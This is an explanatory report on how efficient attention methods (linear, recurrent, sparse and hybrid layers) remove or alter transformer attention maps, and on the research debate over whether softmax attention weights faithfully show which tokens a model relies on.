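# Attention Maps in Efficient Transformers: What Faster Attention Does to Token-Relevance Maps and How They Can Be Recovered

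## What is an attention map, and how do faster methods avoid computing it?

An attention map is a table of numbers that a transformer computes while it processes an input. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models and many image models. Each number in the table is the weight with which one piece of the input takes in information from another. Drawn as a heat map over a sentence or a photograph, the table looks like a record of which parts of the input the model relied on, and many people have used it that way.

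The table takes a lot of computation and memory because its size grows with the square of the input's length, so an input ten times as long needs a table a hundred times as large. Researchers have therefore built faster kinds of attention. Many of these never form the table, and others form only part of it or discard it immediately. Anyone who wants to see which words or image regions a model used must then get that information some other way. A "relevance map" is any assignment of scores to pieces of the input, whether the scores come from attention weights or another calculation.

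### Tokens, heads and attention weights

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are word pieces in text and small square patches in an image. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which revises them. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model from August 2026, has 64 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token, according to the model card from Alibaba's Qwen team.

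Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which does the same calculation with its own learned numbers. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors for that token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token i with the key of token j by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The result, written qᵢ·kⱼ, is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Softmax attention, the standard kind, turns these scores into weights:

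weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query, and the sum runs over every token l that token i may draw on. In a language model that writes from left to right, those are token i itself and the tokens before it. The exponential makes every weight positive and magnifies the differences between scores. The division makes the weights of token i add up to 1. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token i is the average of the values under these weights:

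yᵢ = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

A head's attention map for one input is the matrix of all its attention weights, with a row for each i and a column for each j.

A row of such a map can strongly suggest which tokens the model is using. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight invented pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, then asked for the value of one key. At the position where the model had to answer, one softmax layer placed 0.83 of its weight on that key's pair.

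For n tokens, the table has n rows of up to n weights each, so each head has up to n² weights. Qwen3.8-27B natively accepts 262,144 tokens. At that length, the full table for one head would have about 69 billion entries, or about half as many if the head ignores later tokens. The model has 384 such heads, 24 in each of its 16 softmax layers.

In *Hybrid attention*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes how this affects both computation and memory. While a model reads a prompt, it compares all pairs of positions, so the computation grows quadratically with the prompt's length. While it writes its answer, it computes only one new row of the attention map per token, but it has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, which uses softmax attention in all 64 layers, needs 256 KiB of cache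 per token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of model designs. At its full context of 131,072 tokens, that comes to 32 GiB for a single conversation.

### How linear attention removes the table

Linear attention avoids quadratic computation by changing one function and then reordering a sum. The derivation follows *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026).

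The exponential is what forces a head to treat every pair separately, because exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) does not split into a part that depends only on the query and a part that depends only on the key. So the first step is to replace it with something that does split. Choose a function φ that turns a vector into another vector, apply it to queries and keys separately, and use the product of the results:

exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ≈ φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)

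Papers call φ a feature map, but this report calls it a feature function to avoid confusion with attention maps. No φ with a finite number of outputs reproduces the exponential exactly, and designs differ in how closely they try to approximate it.

With this replacement, the weighted sum of values for token i, leaving out the division for a moment, is

Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ

The vector φ(qᵢ) appears in every term, so it can move outside the sum. This is the ordinary rule that ab + ac equals a(b + c), applied to vectors:

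Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ) φ(qᵢ)

The expression vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ stands for a small grid that holds every entry of vⱼ multiplied by every entry of φ(kⱼ). The large bracket on the right is a sum of such grids, and no query occurs in it. A head can therefore build it up as it reads. If Sᵢ is the bracket after token i, then

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ  and  yᵢ = Sᵢ φ(qᵢ)

The weights can still be scaled to add up to 1, as in softmax, by also keeping a running total of the vectors φ(kⱼ). Cerruti and colleagues leave this step out of their version.

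S is the recurrent state. Its size depends on the lengths of the vectors, not on the number of tokens. Keys and values in Qwen3.8-27B's linear layers have 128 entries each. If φ doesn't change the number of entries, the state of one head at that size has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, whether the input has ten tokens or a million. The number of multiplications changes from roughly n²d to roughly nd², which is smaller when the input has more tokens than a key has entries.

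This procedure never computes a weight for a pair of tokens, because the layer adds up the contributions of all earlier tokens before applying the query. Anyone with the queries and keys can still compute the product φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ) afterwards.

This reduces quality as well as visibility. Cerruti and colleagues explain that the exponential and the softmax division together let a head concentrate sharply on a few tokens, and plain linear attention has neither. It also has no way to remove old information. Each new token adds its grid to the same fixed space, so a query meant to retrieve one value also picks up pieces of others with similar keys. Most later work on linear attention is meant to reduce this interference.

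### Other ways to make attention faster

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, produces the same output as ordinary softmax attention, up to rounding, without storing the full table of weights in main memory. It loads queries, keys and values in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the processor chip, computes the weights for one block, adds the weighted values to a running result and discards the weights. It also keeps a running maximum and a running sum of exponentials so that the final division is correct. The computation still grows quadratically with sequence length. Because the full table is never stored, a user who wants the map has to recompute it from the queries and keys.

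Many rows of an attention table resemble one another, so a product of two much thinner tables can approximate it. Low-rank methods rely on this. Linformer (2020) mixes the n keys into a fixed number of summary keys, say 256, and the n values into the same number of summary values. It then runs ordinary softmax attention over the summaries. This produces 256n weights instead of n², and each weight applies to a blend of many tokens.

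Sparse methods keep the softmax formula but skip most of the token pairs. The simplest is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of the tokens just before it. Newer models often learn which tokens to keep. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, uses a small scoring component called an indexer. For each query, the indexer picks up to 2,048 earlier positions, as Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, and the softmax runs over only those. When the model's context of about a million tokens is full, that is one position in 512.

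State-space models such as Mamba reached a similar design from another direction. They too carry a fixed-size state from token to token, but they shrink the old contents before each write:

Sᵢ = αᵢ Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ kᵢᵀ

This is the form for Mamba-2, in simplified notation. The factor αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token, so the layer can keep its state almost unchanged through unimportant text and clear it when the subject changes. The equation differs from plain linear attention mainly in αᵢ, and Zeng and colleagues call both groups "linear attention". *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) likewise puts the variants under one recurrence and sorts them by whether they add a fixed decay, an input-dependent forget gate, or a delta rule.

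The delta rule changes what the layer writes. A DeltaNet layer first reads out what the state already returns for the new key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + βᵢ (vᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁ φ(kᵢ)) φ(kᵢ)ᵀ

The gate βᵢ, again between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer writes to the state. If the state holds mango=wood and mango=steel appears later in the text, plain linear attention adds the second value to the first and returns a mixture of the two. A delta-rule layer with βᵢ close to 1 and a key of length 1 replaces wood with steel. An early token's weight then depends on everything written after it, so a single query-key product no longer determines that weight.

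Gated DeltaNet combines this with the decay factor αᵢ. Kimi Delta Attention gives each entry of the key its own decay rate, so a layer can keep some kinds of content while dropping others. Gated DeltaNet-2 also splits βᵢ into separate controls for erasing and writing. In experiments by Cerruti and colleagues, which centred on models of 350 million parameters, a Kimi Delta Attention model had the lowest final loss on held-out text.

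Hybrid models consist mostly of linear or recurrent layers, with a few softmax layers placed among them at intervals. The softmax layers are there for recall, because they can go back to any token in their cache, while a fixed-size state cannot hold every earlier token as a separate entry. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), linear layers are good at using stored knowledge and at very short contexts, but recalling something from more than a few hundred tokens back takes attention. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar findings, in which long-range recall depended heavily on a particular set of softmax layers and recurrent layers could replace most of the others with little loss. Cerruti and colleagues found that hybrids generally reached a lower loss than purely linear models but trained more slowly.

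### Which current models use linear or recurrent layers

By late 2026 hybrids are a large minority among models with published designs. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 138 entries in the gallery, of which 23 use DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention or the related Lightning Attention, and 9 use Mamba or similar recurrent layers, which together make up 23 per cent. This count is somewhat generous because retrained versions of Qwen and Kimi models have their own entries. It also leaves out the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one entry, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention.

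The proportions vary considerably among hybrid models. The table counts only the layers that move information between tokens. Its figures for Moonshot's largest model come from the company's model card, *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Linear or recurrent layers | Softmax layers | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 3:1 | Raschka |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 | 3:1 | Qwen |
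| Kimi Linear 48B | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 | about 3:1 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | about 3:1 | *Kimi K3* |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 (sparse) | about 3:1 | Raschka |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 63 Kimi Delta Attention | 9 | 7:1 | Raschka |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | about 4:1 | Raschka |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 | 4:1 | Raschka |
| Granite 4.0-H (1B and 7B) | 36 Mamba-2 | 4 | 9:1 | Zeng and colleagues |

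Papers count the ratio of linear to softmax layers differently, so their figures aren't always directly comparable. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide the total number of linear and softmax layers by the number of softmax layers, so Qwen3.5 is a 4:1 model in their notation and a 3:1 model in most others. Su and colleagues also studied Nemotron-H, an earlier NVIDIA family that combines Mamba-2 with a few unevenly spaced attention layers.

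NVIDIA's motive is speed. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) contrasts attention layers, whose cache grows as the model generates text, with Mamba-2 layers, which store a constant amount. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the same design at 550 billion parameters. In the gallery's figures, Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 12 KiB of cache per token, while the much smaller Granite 4.1 30B uses 256 KiB. Nemotron's cache is smaller by a factor of about five because it has 12 softmax layers to Granite's 64, and by another factor of four because it stores smaller keys and values per layer.

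Not every developer has moved to hybrid models. IBM built Granite 4.0-H as a hybrid, but Granite 4.1 30B, from April 2026, uses softmax attention in every layer. Sliding windows are more common than recurrent layers, appearing in 46 of the 138 entries. Some models combine methods. GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro use linear layers in about three quarters of the stack and sparse selection in the rest, so no layer in either model computes a complete softmax map.

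### What makes a relevance map good

A relevance map is faithful if it matches what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Suppose a program classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a map highlights the word "superb" in a positive review. The map is plausible, but if the program actually based its classification on the reviewer's name, the map is unfaithful. A map that highlighted the name would then be faithful, even though it would look like a mistake.

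Faithfulness is hard to observe directly, so researchers test it indirectly. The deletion test removes or masks tokens from most to least relevant according to the map, and records the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability of the original answer should drop quickly. One difficulty is that a text or image with many tokens removed or masked may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

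The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the tokens in the same order. With a good map, the original answer should return early. For both tests, researchers usually plot the output against the share of tokens removed or restored and report the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

The segmentation test, used for image models, compares the highlighted region with an outline a person has drawn around the object and scores the overlap. This mostly measures plausibility, since a model may recognise a boat by the water around it.

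Evidence recall is the closest equivalent for text. Experimenters count how many of the tokens containing the answer to a question are among the map's highest-scoring tokens. They know which tokens contain the answer because people marked them or because the experimenters inserted them. Prompts like the mango=wood list suit this test well because the answer appears in one known place and the model could not have learned it in training.

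## Why were softmax attention weights read as explanations?

Four properties of softmax weights make an attention map look like a relevance map. No weight is negative, so a reader never has to interpret a weight of −0.3 on a word. Each row adds up to 1, so a reader can treat a weight of 0.83 as 83 per cent of the total. Each weight belongs to one input position, so a program can shade a single word or image patch with it. The weights are also the coefficients that the head uses to mix the values, whereas most other relevance scores are estimates computed afterwards.

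The last property has probably been the most persuasive. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) calls attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much one word counts when a head computes the next vector for another. That is true of one head in one layer, but many readers also took a large weight as a sign that the token mattered to the model's final output. This does not follow, and later experiments often contradicted it.

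### From word alignments to induction heads

The first widely known attention maps came from machine translation. Earlier neural translation systems compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their output got much worse as sentences grew longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a model that went back to the source sentence for every word it produced. The model was a recurrent network, as it predated transformers. For the i-th French word, a small network scored each English position j, a softmax turned the scores into weights αᵢⱼ, and the model took the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

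Bahdanau and colleagues suggested reading αᵢⱼ as the probability that French word i translates English word j, and they plotted the weights for four sentences. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, because English and French mostly share a word order, and it left the diagonal where the order differs. For "European Economic Area", the model put its weight on "Area" when it wrote "zone", then moved the weight back one word at a time to complete the phrase. To write the "l'" of "l'homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun.

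They inferred that the map shows which source positions mattered more for each translated word. Translation suited this reading because anyone who knows both languages can check the matches, although *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found cases where attention and a standard word-alignment program disagreed. The vector at each English position also carried information about the rest of the sentence, so a weight on "Area" was not a weight on that word alone.

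BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, learned from text without any grammatical labels. Clark and colleagues tested whether each of its 144 heads tracked grammatical relations by taking the other word that received the most weight from a given word as the head's prediction. In newspaper text, one head matched direct objects to their verbs 86.8 per cent of the time, while the best fixed rule, always choosing the word two places to the left, was right 40 per cent of the time. Another head matched determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3 per cent accuracy, against 51.7 per cent for a fixed rule. A third connected pronouns and other repeated mentions to an earlier mention in 65 per cent of cases, close to the 69 per cent achieved by a simple rule-based system.

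Here the maps were read as evidence that BERT had learned a good deal of English syntax. A classifier that combined all the heads with information about the words found the correct grammatical parent of 77 per cent of words. But no single head did well at grammar overall, and for some relations the best head barely beat a fixed rule. A head's agreement with standard grammar also does not show whether BERT's predictions depend on that head.

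The maps were even more striking in images. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained image models without labels using DINO, a method in which one copy of a network learns to match the output of another copy that sees different crops of the same picture. These models have an extra class token that gathers information from all the patches, and its attention weights in the last layer traced the outlines of objects.

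Caron and colleagues ran a segmentation test on the patches that held 60 per cent of a head's weight. They measured the overlap with hand-drawn outlines as the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover together. The overlap was 45.9 per cent for DINO, 27.3 per cent for the same architecture trained with labels, and 22.0 per cent for their baseline of random masks or weights. They concluded that the model had learned where objects are without being shown. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found comparable overlaps in three other self-supervised models, but this isn't a general rule. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) found that DINO's successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, score far below it at picking out objects, though that comparison uses similarities between patches rather than attention maps.

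*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) connected a pattern in the attention map to a specific ability, continuing repeated sequences. The heads that do this are called induction heads. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" puts its weight on the earlier "sat", which makes "sat" more likely as the next word. This requires another head in an earlier layer, which copies into each token's vector some information about the token before it, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came just before. The induction head then puts its weight on the token whose record matches the current token.

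Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two tests on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's score. Only the first of these can be seen in the attention map. Across 34 transformers, they found that such heads form early in training, just as the models suddenly get better at using earlier context. They inferred that induction heads might account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced this ability, which is causal evidence, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

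Later work added some causal evidence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task. The performance of a model with 3 billion parameters fell greatly but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The interpretation of induction heads is the best supported of these historical readings because researchers intervened on the heads as well as looking at their maps.

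### Attention rollout

Induction heads also show why a single layer's map can mislead. The weight falls on "sat", but the head locates "sat" using information that came from "cat". After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of tokens, so a weight in a later layer applies to that mixture, not just to the word originally at that position. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) reports that the weights above the third layer of a six-layer model were almost uniform.

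Their method, attention rollout, follows the mixture back to the input. It first averages the maps of all the heads in a layer into one matrix W. It then allows for the residual connection, which adds each token's old vector to the output of attention, so that the token keeps a copy of itself. Rollout counts the copy and the attention output as equal halves:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

I is the identity matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. For a model with m layers, rollout multiplies the results together, with the last layer on the left:

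R = Aₘ … A₂ A₁

The entry in row i and column j of R estimates what share of token i's final vector came from input token j. The multiplication takes the product of the shares along each route from j to i through the layers and adds these products over all routes.

Suppose a two-layer classifier receives a summary token followed by "not good", and predicts the label from the summary token's final vector. Each row of this table lists one token's attention weights on the summary token, "not" and "good", in that order. The weights are invented.

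| Layer and token | W | A |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, summary | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |
| Layer 2, summary | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 |

In layer 2 the summary token puts 0.7 of its weight on "good" and only 0.1 on "not", so the last map on its own suggests that the model overlooked the negation. Rollout counts three routes from "not" to the final summary token, which pass through the summary token, "not" and "good" in layer 1:

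0.60 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.365

The same calculation gives 0.255 for "good" and 0.38 for the summary token. "Not" now ranks above "good", because the position of "good" already contained much of the information from "not" after layer 1. The three results are still positive and add up to 1, but only because every layer's weights have those properties too.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. However, the raw weights of the first layer had already reached 0.69. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the maps with a gradient-based importance score instead, and both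 methods did badly, with correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout assumes an equal split between copy and attention output, and it ignores what the value vectors contain. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in models that read from left to right, rollout favours early tokens because all later tokens can attend to them. It has still remained popular. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), for example, discusses rollout as a way to interpret a physics model while acknowledging the dispute over whether attention explains anything.

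### What people use attention maps for now

Much current work uses attention maps as components of tools. These tools rely on different properties of the map, so a model without one may need several replacements.

Some tools use attention weights to find the passage that an answer came from. Averaging the weights over all heads works well for some models and badly for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore introduces AT2, a method that gives each head its own coefficient. AT2 fits the coefficients once per model by removing random parts of the context and measuring how the probability of the answer changes. It can then attribute a new answer using only a weighted sum of attention weights. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that repeat the removals for every answer, and it needed several times less computation.

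In a long conversation, the passage with the most weight is often something the model wrote earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) therefore repeats the attribution, first for the answer and then for the turns it is attributed to, until it reaches the original source. On airline and retail customer-service conversations, this raised the average share of original sources found with two attention-based methods from 18 to 87 per cent.

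Most of that gain came from the repetition. A text-similarity search that used no attention still found 76.5 per cent of the sources when Tang and colleagues applied it repeatedly. Attention was much better at recovering the steps in between. Plain averaging scored 52 to 55 out of 100 in the two main models, against 15 for text similarity. However, the maps came from small open models reading conversations that GPT-4.1 had written, and language models had produced the reference answers. So the maps were good at finding relevant passages, but the test could not show what GPT-4.1 had relied on.

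Researchers also use attention maps to find retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long text. The usual test hides a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks a question about it. A head's score rises when the model copies a word from the hidden sentence while that head's largest weight is on the same word. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) counts any head that scores at least 0.01 as a retrieval head, and *DySCO* (2026) reports that retrieval heads typically make up less than 5 per cent of all heads.

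*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the copying test misses heads that retrieve by meaning, so newer tests add up the attention weight on the relevant passages instead. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used prompts with two to ten relevant records. Mean coverage of those records was about 81 per cent for the top 32 heads of a Qwen model and 80 per cent for the top six of a Gemma model. Using attention this way requires a separate map for each head rather than a single relevance map for the whole model.

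Attention maps can also help flag statements that the source does not support. Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024) compares how much weight each attention head puts on the source with how much it puts on the text the model has just written. A low share for the source is a warning sign. But the informative heads are in different places in different models, and a detector of this kind did little better than chance on models that were not used to train it.

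*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. It averaged 69.4 on unfamiliar models, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 59.8 for a detector that used only the probabilities the model gave to its own words. LEMON also uses those probabilities, and a version without attention scored 64.5, so the attention maps added about five points.

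Getting the maps means giving up fast code such as FlashAttention. In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' test on a 13-billion-parameter model, monitoring added 6 to 8 per cent to the running time. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes full maps as impractical for long outputs such as code. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) offers a substitute for this use, which scores reliance on the source using the model's hidden vectors instead of the maps.

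Image researchers use the maps for weakly supervised segmentation, which trains a model to outline objects using pictures that have only labels such as "dog". The class token's attention provides a rough outline, and further steps refine it. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to line drawings, which have no colour or texture, in *LASA*. They found that early-layer maps captured the overall layout and later-layer maps captured object parts and places where strokes cross, so they combine maps from several layers.

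*Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) lists overlaps of about 71 to 77 per cent on a standard set of photographs for methods that learn from whole-image labels, though not all of these methods start from attention maps. The best performs about as well as methods that learn from hand-drawn boxes. A map used for segmentation has to be plausible, but it doesn't have to be faithful to how the model made its prediction.

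## Do softmax attention weights show which tokens a model uses?

Attention weights are a noisy guide to which tokens a model uses. Large weights often fall on tokens that matter, but they also fall on tokens that hardly affect the output, and how often they do so varies with the model and the task. In 2019, researchers began testing this directly by comparing attention weights with other estimates of importance and by changing the weights in trained models to see whether the predictions changed. The results help show how much is lost when a faster method no longer produces the map.

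Most of the early tests used text classifiers built on recurrent networks, usually LSTMs, rather than transformers. The network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model predicts from that average. Each text has only one row of attention weights, so these models are easier to test than a transformer with hundreds of heads.

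### The case against attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of token importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on film reviews, news articles, medical records, question answering and sentence pairs.

The two other measures of importance were gradients and leave-one-out importance. A gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a very small change in a word's input. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the prediction when the word is removed. Kendall's τ was used to compare the rankings of words. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. At 0.4, two rankings put 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

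For the LSTM models, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, and between attention and leave-one-out importance from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out importance agreed more closely with each other than attention did with either, except on the sentence pairs.

Next, Jain and Wallace changed the weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and for many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word had a large weight originally. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model put most of its weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Putting most of the weight on "was" also gave a score of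 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that a heat map highlighting "waste" is therefore misleading, because one highlighting "was" would fit the prediction equally well.

Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the prediction a great deal. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in these records almost determine the diagnosis, and that the model can't make the same prediction from the other words.

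Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores give the ground truth about a model. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods tend to disagree with one another, so a low correlation with one of them does not prove that attention is at fault. Irrelevant words could also lower τ by adding noise, although Jain and Wallace pointed out that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

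In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their main models combine words into sentences and then sentences into a document, and they tested the weights on sentences.

Removing the largest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of the test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. This surprised Serrano and Smith because the models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. One likely reason is that the sentences carry overlapping information. If several of them show that a question is about sport, the model can make the same prediction without any one of them.

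They then removed weights one after another until the predicted class changed, which should take few removals if the weights are ranked well. Removing the largest attention weights first often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking the weights by their gradients often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models whose word vectors included context, the gradient ranking gave a smaller set of decisive weights for more than half of the texts. The decision therefore often did not depend most on the largest weights. The test was also lenient, since it measured only whether a weight reflects the importance of a vector entering the attention layer, not the importance of the original word.

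### What the reply answered

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, after training, without checking whether any attention layer would produce them. The average film review has 179 words and the model predicts only one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

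They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. On two news tasks, replacing the learned weights with equal weights lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01, so shuffling the weights on such tasks would have little effect. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete adversarial models to match the original model's predictions while producing attention maps as different from the original's as possible. This is a harder test than changing attention weights after training, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. On each of the four remaining datasets, they found an adversarial model whose maps differed substantially from the original's and whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the original's.

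Finally, they gave the weights to a much simpler model, which processes each word independently of its neighbours and averages the results using the weights it is given. Weights that identify important words should help this model. The table shows F1 scores for adversaries trained under a stronger requirement to differ.

| Dataset | Original model | Adversary | Simple model with original weights | Simple model with equal weights | Simple model with adversary's weights |
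|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |

The clearest evidence comes from the long film reviews. The adversary predicted as well as the original model there, but its weights hurt the simple model's predictions, while the original weights improved them. The diabetes result is weaker evidence because the adversary was less accurate than the original model. On anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the skewed data and to the adversary's maps staying closer to the original ones.

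The reply therefore answers the charge that learned weights are arbitrary, because they contain information about which words matter for the task and most of the adversarial weights do not. But the words that help another model may not be the ones the original model relied on. The reply also doesn't explain why the learned weights correlate weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the adversarial weights should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation of a prediction, but should worry people less if they only need a plausible one.

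Later work suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a broader set of experiments in which attention weights did correlate with feature importance, but warns that the evidence comes from few architectures and applications. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a 2022 argument that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

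Even within one model, attention weights can reflect importance for some inputs but not others. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) studied a detector of fake speech whose attention map covers 13 layers of a speech network instead of tokens. Won removed each layer from the attention calculation and measured how much accuracy fell. The rank correlation between a layer's attention weight and the drop in accuracy was 0.62 for replayed recordings but −0.28 for synthetic speech. Thirteen layers are too few for precise estimates. The map was almost identical when Won resampled the data, so a stable map can still misrepresent which layers matter.

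### Large weights on small values

One reason for the gap between weight and importance follows directly from the attention formula. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring each token's contribution by the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

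contribution(i, j) = ‖weight(i, j) f(xⱼ)‖ = weight(i, j) × ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, f(xⱼ) is the value computed from xⱼ and multiplied by the head's output matrix, and the double bars stand for length. In this invented example, the input to a head is "not good" followed by a separator token, which BERT places at the end of a passage.

| Token | Weight | Length of f(xⱼ) | Contribution | Share of total |
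|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 52% |
| "good" | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 39% |
| Separator | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 9% |

The separator makes the smallest contribution, although a heat map of the weights would make it look dominant. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Separators had very large weights, as Clark and colleagues had already reported, but small contributions. The larger a separator's weight, the shorter its value tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gave shorter values to common words than to rare ones, a difference the weights did not show.

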